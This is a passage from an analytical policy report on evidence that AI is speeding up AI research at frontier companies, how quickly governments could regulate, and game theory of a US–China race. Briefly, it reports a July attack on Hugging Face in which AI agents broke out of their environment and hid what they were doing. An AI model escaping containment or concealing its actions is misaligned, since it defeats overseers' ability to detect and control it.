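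People still direct the research. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. If METR's central estimate is right, a large acceleration has come well before full automation, which would surprise people on both sides, including the AI Futures Project member who put the effect of current systems below 50%.

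### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The first step separates algorithms from chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add:

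growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency

These rates are logarithmic, so every doubling counts the same. Suppose training compute and efficiency used to contribute one unit each, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training compute still contributes one, efficiency must contribute three, so algorithms must be improving three times as fast as before. If training compute used to contribute half as much as efficiency, algorithms must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. This step assumes that a point on the capability index always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute.

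The second step calculates how much more productive research labour must be for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Labour is only one input to research, and Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weight on labour and compute. The pace of research is then proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. This step also assumes that compute for experiments has kept growing at its old rate.

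The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. If labour and compute together had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at the old pace, they would have to grow eightfold a year to keep algorithms improving three times as fast. Human staff and chips still grow at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. After several months at that pace, Cotra thinks the speed-up in labour might need to be about 10-fold, though it could be much more or less.

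The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The table applies the first two steps to different estimates of the overall speed-up, assuming that training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally. The last column gives compute two thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill did:

| Overall progress | Algorithms | Labour, equal weights | Labour, compute two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
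| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 4.1× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 5.8× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× | 22× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 125× |

The speed-up in labour could therefore be anywhere from about 3-fold to more than 100-fold within the range METR considers unsurprising. Stronger bottlenecks would imply an even larger speed-up. If the substitution parameter p were −0.4, with equal weights, researchers would have to be about 22 times as productive for algorithms to improve three times as fast. If p were −1, no amount of labour would be enough, because algorithms could improve at most twice as fast as before. METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with a severe compute bottleneck, unless much of the acceleration came from something other than labour.

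Cotra notes that her 10-fold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they voted with emoji, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The two figures also no longer agree if compute has two thirds of the weight.

A 10-fold speed-up in Cotra's sense means that each researcher does everything, including thinking, ten times as fast. This is worth more than hiring nine assistants per researcher, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. The standard is therefore demanding, and it is fair to doubt that a model could meet it while still needing people to choose research directions.

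Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The mechanism is plausible, but the extrapolation starts from one year of data at one company. The third step of her argument implies that progress would gradually slow again if AI stopped getting better at research.

### What the companies count

Anthropic introduced three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One is the share of its AI research that Claude leads, which the company put at less than 1% in February and 26% in August. The other two cover the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute.

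The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale designed by Epoch AI. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. By August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

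Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't translate directly into speed. If it is a share of working time, then by Amdahl's law research would go only about 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its part instantly. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, most of the gain must come from work that people and AI do together. The figure also doesn't show whether Claude leads the important tasks or the routine ones, and it relies on Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

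Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that full automation could be close by the end of that year. But the last tasks are likely to be the hardest for AI, so rapid growth from 1% to 26% does not guarantee a similar rise from 80% to 100%.

Counts of code have similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, argues that eight times as much code still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive. If coding is a third of the work and combines with the rest as in the Cobb-Douglas case, a researcher who produces eight times as much code and does everything else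 at the old speed achieves 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much. But Kwa assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the researcher achieves only about 1.6 times as much.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey that had coarse answer options and counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to explain what question it put to staff and how long they spent answering it.

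OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a better way to interpret such figures. It separates inputs, such as the use of agents and how researchers spend their time, from outputs, such as code, experiments and a capability index. OpenAI had earlier found that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That share is an input, and a company could use the compute on agents whose work it later throws away. Only the capability index measures the finished models, so a rise in agent use is good evidence of acceleration only if the index also starts to rise faster.

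### Tests of released models

Outsiders can test released models without a company's permission. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and a programming test called WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the later data.

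Progress had accelerated on three measures. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. This pattern suggests that a new training method sped up progress once, whereas a feedback loop would keep speeding it up. But several continuously accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data did not rule out a loop.

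WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. METR's assessment is limited too, since Anthropic may have sped up mainly on tasks of this kind.

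A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, estimates that time horizons now grow about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, which would cut the doubling time from about seven and a half months to three and a half. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in the same benchmark, beginning in October 2024. The commentary forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was small, but they can't keep increasing it faster than their total budget.

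Revenue is an even less direct measure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. This can happen even when no company's own growth speeds up.

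Epoch AI's tests still showed no recent speed-up in August, which seems to contradict METR. The difference is partly due to unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the newer internal models were added. Outside tests may therefore detect an acceleration several months late, when governments most need early warning.

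### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

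Google DeepMind's self-assessment is the best evidence against a general acceleration, because it compares heavy use of AI with the capability of the resulting models and finds no clear effect. It doesn't refute METR's findings at Anthropic, because companies may differ in how well they use AI, and an index can miss an acceleration that has only just started. The comparison is also limited because outsiders assessed Anthropic and the two companies use different indexes.

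The company's position may also have changed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on November 29. He meant that AI helps build its successors, a much weaker claim than full autonomy. He gave no figures, so the remark is poor evidence of how large the effect is. He might have been describing models newer than those in the October data, or taking a more generous view of the same trend.

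### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

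The private version of the same risk report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

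METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In Cotra's personal opinion, METR's assessment shows that Anthropic has already met it.

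If METR's central estimate is right, Cotra is probably correct, because the framework requires only that AI be a plausible cause and METR credits it with most of the acceleration. But the choice of baseline could change the answer. If Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, the fair comparison is with a faster rate, and an acceleration of 1.4 would be well short of the threshold. No available measurement can distinguish an acceleration of 1.9 from one of 2.1, so a company that has to act only once it is sure of a doubling could wait a long time. If it had to act unless it could rule out a doubling, it would have had to act by the summer. A law based on such a threshold would need to specify which rule applies.

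### Observations that would settle the dispute

The reaction to METR's assessment supports CSET's warning that new data might not settle the disagreement, which could make an intelligence explosion hard to detect or rule out in advance. Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising and changed his views only slightly. A sceptic can also accept the doubling but expect it to fade once companies have used up the easy gains on tasks that can be graded.

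The two sides make different predictions. Suppose training compute keeps growing at its present rate through 2027. If Anthropic's index then rises at three or four times the old rate, that would be strong evidence that the acceleration compounds. If its growth falls back to about 1.3 times the old rate, the past year was more likely a one-off gain. Growth that stays at twice the old rate would be harder to interpret, since it would mean that AI's growing help was just offsetting the difficulty of finding new ideas. A slowdown would not persuade those who expect the explosion only after full automation.

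A company could replace METR's 80% guess with a measurement by randomly choosing some research teams to work with an older model for a few weeks. It would have to compare the teams' useful improvements to its models, since teams with the better AI would produce more code and experiments even if that work wasn't useful. The experiment would be expensive for a company racing its competitors, which is a reason for a government to pay for it or require it.

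Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that vary researchers' compute budgets to test the main bottleneck, compute. If researchers with the same AI tools but half the chips found only about half as many improvements, adding more AI labour would soon stop helping much.

Better evidence on open-ended work would show whether AI is speeding up more of research than the benchmarks measure. If newer agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test chose good research directions and abandoned bad ones without human help, that would remove the strongest evidence that humans will remain a bottleneck. If agents kept failing the test while their benchmark scores kept rising, that would support the view that AI is speeding up only part of research.

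A single evaluator should also use the same methods at several companies, including on their unreleased models. This would show whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind are progressing differently or only measuring progress differently. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor figures such as the share of research that AI leads. Governments could see more than the public does without exposing commercial secrets. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for its evidence. Officials could then examine the redacted analysis of bottlenecks without waiting a year to see whether progress keeps accelerating.

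## Whether governments can act in time

If officials read METR's full evidence tomorrow and found it alarming, they would still have to agree on what it meant, choose a measure, find or create the legal power to impose it, hire people and make companies comply. How long that takes depends on both procedure and whether politicians want to act. Governments with suitable existing powers have acted within days, while those that wrote new laws for AI have taken from one year to more than five.

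### From the first alarm to a decision

The July attack on Hugging Face tested the early stages of a response. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had broken out. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August, so outsiders knew the main facts within weeks.

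A trend is harder to establish than an incident. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate the acceleration there, and experts still disagree about what its estimate means.

Governments can reach a decision quickly if it needs no new law. On the weekend of September 12, Amodei called for slower development, and the White House and six companies signed their accord on September 29. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan reports that the companies agreed on dates in early December, after meeting an administration task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. The first deadline, for hiring auditors and forming internal safety teams, is December 31, which is 93 days after the signing, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

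Governments gain some of this speed by being less open. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The White House had not published the framework 99 days later, when a group of advocacy organisations asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without seeing it, outsiders could not judge whether the reviews would catch anything important.

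### Five years for the EU AI Act

Writing a law, hiring staff and enforcing it take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. The original proposal regulated AI according to its use, such as hiring or policing, and had no duties aimed at general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through the negotiations, and legislators had to add those duties to a text that officials had designed around particular uses.

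The Act then took effect in stages, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The AI Office, which oversees those developers for the Commission, gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026, more than 63 months after the proposal. It can now demand documents, give experts access to a model's source code to evaluate it, and fine the model's developer.

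Staffing has been slow too. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Member states enforce other parts of the Act, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point was. The AI Office itself started promptly, though, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

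The 63 months somewhat overstate the delay, because the law affected companies before anyone could enforce it. According to the European Commission, most developers of the most advanced models signed the code of practice, and the AI Office spent the year before August 2026 collecting information from them and discussing how to reduce risks. Companies that wanted good relations with a future regulator had a reason to cooperate, though one that expected to gain a decisive lead within months might not care about those relations.

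The EU has moved faster when it already had a suitable law or bill. In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform X, the Commission opened an investigation into X's Grok tool under an existing law on digital services. Legislators then used a package of amendments to the AI Act to ban systems that generate such images without consent, and the ban took effect on December 2. The same package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Some of the AI Act's central rules will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed.

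### Twelve months in California, thirteen years at the UN

California was much quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. But work had begun earlier, with a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. The governor vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for advice, which shaped SB 53. Counting from SB 1047, the process took 23 months and produced a law that mostly requires disclosure.

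The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, are the discouraging case. Governments talked for 13 years before agreeing in November to start developing rules, and they gave themselves two more years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but big arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The agreement doesn't settle whether the rules will be legally binding, and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), found no firm commitment in it.

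The forum works by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up everyone else. In 1996, countries that wanted to ban landmines got round this by negotiating among themselves outside it. They signed a treaty 14 months later, without the United States, Russia or China. Countries that want a treaty on frontier AI would struggle to do the same, because nearly all the companies it would need to cover are American or Chinese.

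### Responses that took days

The UK government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on March 19, 2020, and it became law six days later. Officials had already drafted much of it in case of a flu pandemic. Parliament could also see the emergency, since hospitals were filling up and other countries had closed their schools.

Export controls can be even quicker. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department published broad restrictions on selling AI chips to China, some of which took effect the same day. The department needed no new law because Congress had passed the underlying one in 2018. But Nvidia soon designed a chip for China that stayed just within the limits, and the department took until October 2023 to close the gap. If a hasty rule took a year to correct during an intelligence explosion, the correction could come too late to matter.

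Measures that one official can impose are also easy to remove. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require companies to start reporting their largest training runs within 90 days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

### The timetables beside the growth model

In the simple growth model, if the first doubling of AI software efficiency takes three months, ten doublings take 10 months when the returns to research (r) are 2, 30 months when r is 1, and 160 months when r is 0.7. The table gives the number of those ten doublings that AI companies would complete during each government response, assuming the response begins on the day AI systems take over all the research.

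| Response | Time | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Coronavirus Act, introduction to law | 6 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White House Accord, signing to first deadline | 3 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SB 53, introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| FRONTIER Act, passage to deadline for hiring evaluators | 18 months | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | 23 months | 10 | 7 | 4 |
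| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement of model rules | 63 months | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| UN weapons talks, start to planned rules | 15 years | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the 10-month case, governments could use only the powers they already had and agreements that companies were willing to sign. In the 30-month case, a determined legislature could pass a law on California's timetable and still influence the later, more dangerous models. The 160-month case leaves time to pass legislation like the AI Act and correct it several times, but not to negotiate a treaty that takes as long as the autonomous weapons talks.

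Some forecasts leave less time than the 10-month case. The simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* give about a 40% chance that an explosion would compress at least three years of progress into four months, and about a 10% chance that it would compress at least ten years into the same time. At that speed, the companies that signed the White House Accord would have hired their auditors about a month before the four months ended.

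However, governments don't have to wait until AI does all the research, which Clark thinks will probably happen by the end of 2028. A disclosure law introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in January 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act by the middle of 2027, the largest companies would have to hire evaluators by the end of 2028. A law on the EU's timetable would be enforceable in the spring of 2032. Starting a year earlier would help about as much as cutting a year from the process, and legislatures wouldn't have to change how they work.

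AI could also shorten some stages. Chan and colleagues want governments to find safe ways to use AI in making policy. AI could help officials read company reports, compare drafts and look for loopholes such as the one Nvidia found, but it would do little to speed up a vote that legislators don't want to hold.

### Why law lags behind technology

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change a new technology but can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Faster legislation wouldn't solve this, since a law passed quickly may address the wrong harm. Collingridge preferred decisions that people could easily reverse once they had learned more.

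In 2011, Gary Marchant, an American law professor, described a different cause, which he called the pacing problem (unrelated to proposals to pace AI). He argued that technology was developing faster and faster, while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. His remedies included laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and voluntary standards that experts can update without a vote.

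In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei argues that both problems apply to AI. Congress can take several years to pass one law, while AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. He expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if existing trends continue for another year or two, so a bill might be outdated before it passes.

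Amodei says this put safety advocates in a difficult position, because they expected AI to transform policy within a few years, but anyone who judged it by its current abilities saw something more like a new app. The advocates therefore asked for measures that would make later action easier, such as disclosure laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effect on jobs. He worries that governments' early steps towards binding rules are at least a year behind the technology.

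The argument explains well why politicians did little before 2026. It is less useful for deciding what to do now, because the Collingridge dilemma remains. Governments know much more about AI's hacking ability than in 2023, but they still don't know which safeguards would work on a system that builds its own successors. Amodei also accepts that governments are often slow for good reason, because their powers are dangerous when officials use them hastily. The court hearing in Anthropic's draft bill would protect companies from rash officials but add a step to the response.

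### Powers that wait for a trigger

Conditional rules like those Winter and Bullock suggest would avoid much of the delay. Such a law would have to define the trigger, specify who decides whether it has been met, list what officials may then do, and set an end date for their powers.

Suppose a law restricts automated research once AI leads half of a company's research, and companies report that share every three months. In the worst case, a company reaches half the day after it files a report. Officials find out three months later and take two weeks to check the figure, so the restriction begins after three and a half months. With monthly reports, it would begin after six weeks. Once governments have the power to restrict research, reporting is the slowest stage, and more frequent reports are much easier to arrange than faster legislation.

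The restriction could begin automatically or require an official's decision. An automatic restriction would prevent officials from delaying under pressure from companies, but it would also punish a company for a measurement error, and companies would have a strong reason to keep the reported number just below the threshold. An official can consider other evidence but may hesitate until it is too late. The best design is probably a restriction that starts automatically and ends if an official publicly certifies that it isn't needed. Officials could then correct a false alarm, but they would have to take responsibility for letting a company continue.

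Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later because successive presidents kept renewing it. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except a favourite. Both dangers are reasons for the powers to expire quickly unless a legislature, rather than the official who uses them, extends them.

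Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments agree in advance with data centre operators on how to pause particular research workloads without shutting down a whole site. Otherwise an official with full legal authority might have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off the hospitals and banks that use the same data centre.

### Money and share prices

Laws with triggers still need enough votes to pass, and a lot of money depends on AI continuing to advance. Martin, who used to help run the US government's reviews of foreign investment, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. AI stocks fell after the two companies' leaders called in September for a slowdown. He cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, so a decision that hurt these companies would probably affect the whole economy.

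That figure makes the economy look more dependent on AI than it is, because much of the money buys imported equipment. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. But politicians may react more to a falling stock market than to GDP statistics, since many voters have retirement savings in shares.

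The share offerings also create some pressure in the other direction. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. Companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks, which is why Anthropic's filing includes a warning about its acceleration threshold.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president and investors in the company, started in August 2025. Its aims include blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition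 that the money not be spent on elections.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from official records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, the contests in which parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York. Even legislators who never face such a campaign can see from spending on that scale that a position on AI can end a career.

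The networks then pulled back, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger over data centres and the threat to jobs. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

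Public First has an obvious interest in that interpretation, and Republicans may have lost because of their party rather than their donors. The retreat is better evidence, because it reflects what well-funded professional campaigners thought voters would tolerate. It suggests that open support from the industry has become a liability, but companies can still lobby without it, for example by helping a congressional office write a bill long after an election.

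### The fight over state laws

Much of the US debate over AI regulation is about who should regulate. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Supporters of a single national standard have a reasonable case, because a company trains a frontier model once for the whole country, and fifty different sets of testing rules would waste the time of scarce experts.

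But states have been the fastest American legislators on AI, and if Congress overrides their laws without replacing them, it removes the only rules in force. There is little support for doing that. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. It is harder to settle which federal rules would be a fair exchange for state laws, and while Congress argues about it, neither level of government has much reason to start anything ambitious. Congress could reduce the risk of a period without rules by keeping state laws in force until federal evaluators have started work.

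Party division is less of an obstacle here than on many other subjects. The proposed ban on superintelligence comes from the left, but the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both have Republican and Democratic sponsors. The sharper split is between those Republicans and the White House, which prefers voluntary agreements. Opponents of regulation can appeal to both parties' fear of losing to China, since legislators don't want to slow down the United States while China continues.

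The current bills also have limited time to pass. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

### What changed in 2026

The heads of the leading companies publicly asked for limits, which removed one of the best excuses for inaction, that all the companies considered regulation unworkable. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that lawmakers responded to Amodei's September essay with demands that went further, calling for a ban on superintelligence and for liability laws that would make companies pay for the harm their models cause.

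Voters had favoured regulation before any of this. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. This is weak evidence about how people vote, because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing and weren't asked whether AI matters more to them than prices or healthcare. The super PACs' retreat suggests that AI has begun to matter in elections, though mostly through concerns about data centres and jobs, which a politician could address without doing anything about automated research.

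None of these changes has yet produced a federal law. The binding measures in force all predate the September essay, and the main new federal commitment is the voluntary accord. Political will has clearly grown, but so far only enough for measures that place little burden on the companies.

### Warning events and hasty laws

Many people expect an AI disaster to force governments to act. The Hugging Face attack alarmed people in the industry, and Martin notes that the agents hid what they were doing. But the attack led to a debate and an accord rather than emergency legislation, perhaps because no one died.

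History suggests that a disaster helps most when legislators have already studied a solution. Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but his bill was stuck until July 1962, when Americans learned that a government scientist had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the US market. That October, Congress passed the law, which required companies to prove that new drugs work. It became the basis of modern drug regulation, though economists still argue about how many useful medicines it delayed.

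In 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Much of it also came from proposals officials had already prepared, but legislators had little time to examine the final text. In 2015, Congress ended the mass collection of phone records that the government had justified under the Act. A ready draft can therefore help a law pass quickly without ensuring that it is good. The drug law, by contrast, benefited from years of public hearings in which companies and critics had looked for its faults.

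This makes hearings useful even on AI bills that can't pass now. After a disaster, a bill that experts had criticized and legislators had revised would be much safer to pass than one a frightened committee wrote in six weeks. The bills of 2026 differ greatly in what they would stop, so which one legislators refine could matter more than the disaster itself.

An intelligence explosion might not provide a warning event, since the first visible sign might be a new model that seemed merely impressive. If governments rely on a disaster to create the political will to act, the disaster could come after their chance to act has passed.

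Governments can test how quickly they would respond to an intelligence explosion before one happens. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate one. An exercise with real officials, company staff and data centre operators could time each stage, from the moment a company's monitors raise an alarm to the moment an operator stops the right chips. If the exercise took six weeks, organisers could find out who had been waiting for whom. If no participant had the authority to order the chips stopped, legislators would know to create that power first.

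## Whether rival states could agree and check compliance

A government that could stop its own companies within days couldn't stop a rival's. Nearly all frontier companies are American or Chinese, so a limit on only one country would mostly change who leads. Both governments would accept a limit only if each preferred joint restraint to a race and trusted that it could catch the other cheating before the other gained an advantage from it.

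### Preferring restraint but racing anyway

Suppose that each of two countries can either hold back or race to superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets an outcome worth 1. A country that races alone wins a prize worth V, unless it loses control of what it has built. That happens with probability x and leaves both countries with nothing. The country that held back gets nothing in either case. Against a rival that holds back, racing is the better choice if

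V(1 − x) > 1

If the winner took everything the two would otherwise have shared, V would be 2, and racing would be worthwhile at any risk below 50%. If winning were worth only 25% more than an even split, racing would be worthwhile only at risks below 20%.

When a country gains an advantage by racing while the other holds back, the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Each races whatever the other does, though both end up worse off than if both had held back, and only a penalty for cheating can change their choice. Without that advantage, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each wants to hold back as long as the other does.

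Even in a stag hunt, a country may race because it fears that its rival will. Suppose V is 2, a lone racer has a 60% risk of disaster, and the risk rises to 70% when both countries race and cut corners. If the rival races and each country has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 and holding back is worth nothing. A country would have to be more than 60% sure that its rival would hold back before holding back became the better choice. Inspections could provide that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections would have to do more, exposing cheating early enough for others to take away the cheater's gain.

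American officials mostly talk as if winning the AI race would bring large gains at a manageable risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But public statements are a poor guide to what a government would accept, because a government that hopes for a deal also gains by looking ready to race.

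*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) modelled teams that could go faster by skimping on safety, and found that the danger grew as teams learned more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to skimp further. Ideally, then, inspections would confirm that a country was within the limit without revealing how close to the limit it was.

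### What a short lead is worth

The size of the prize depends on how fast AI can improve itself. In the simple growth model, suppose two countries with equal numbers of chips automate AI research a few months apart, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes each of them three months. The table gives the leader's advantage in software efficiency at the moment it completes its tenth doubling:

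| Returns to research (r) | Three-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 times | 676 times |
| 1.2 | 6 times | 51 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 1.04 times | 1.12 times |

If r is 2, a three-month lead amounts to more than a hundredfold advantage. If r is 0.7, even an eight-month lead shrinks to a 12% advantage, so a country could discover a breach late and still have time to respond.

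The model's large numbers are probably too high. The follower could steal the leader's AI model or train on its outputs, and the leader would slow down as it approached the limits of what software can do. The model also does not account for the United States having far more chips than China.

A government that expects a fast transition won't necessarily want to race. Speed raises V, but it also raises x, because the winner has less time to make its system safe. Diplomacy is hardest when a government expects an intelligence explosion and trusts its own engineers to control the result.

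Disagreement about how fast AI will progress is another obstacle. A Chinese official who expects gradual progress could reasonably see an American proposal to freeze development as an attempt to keep China in second place.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

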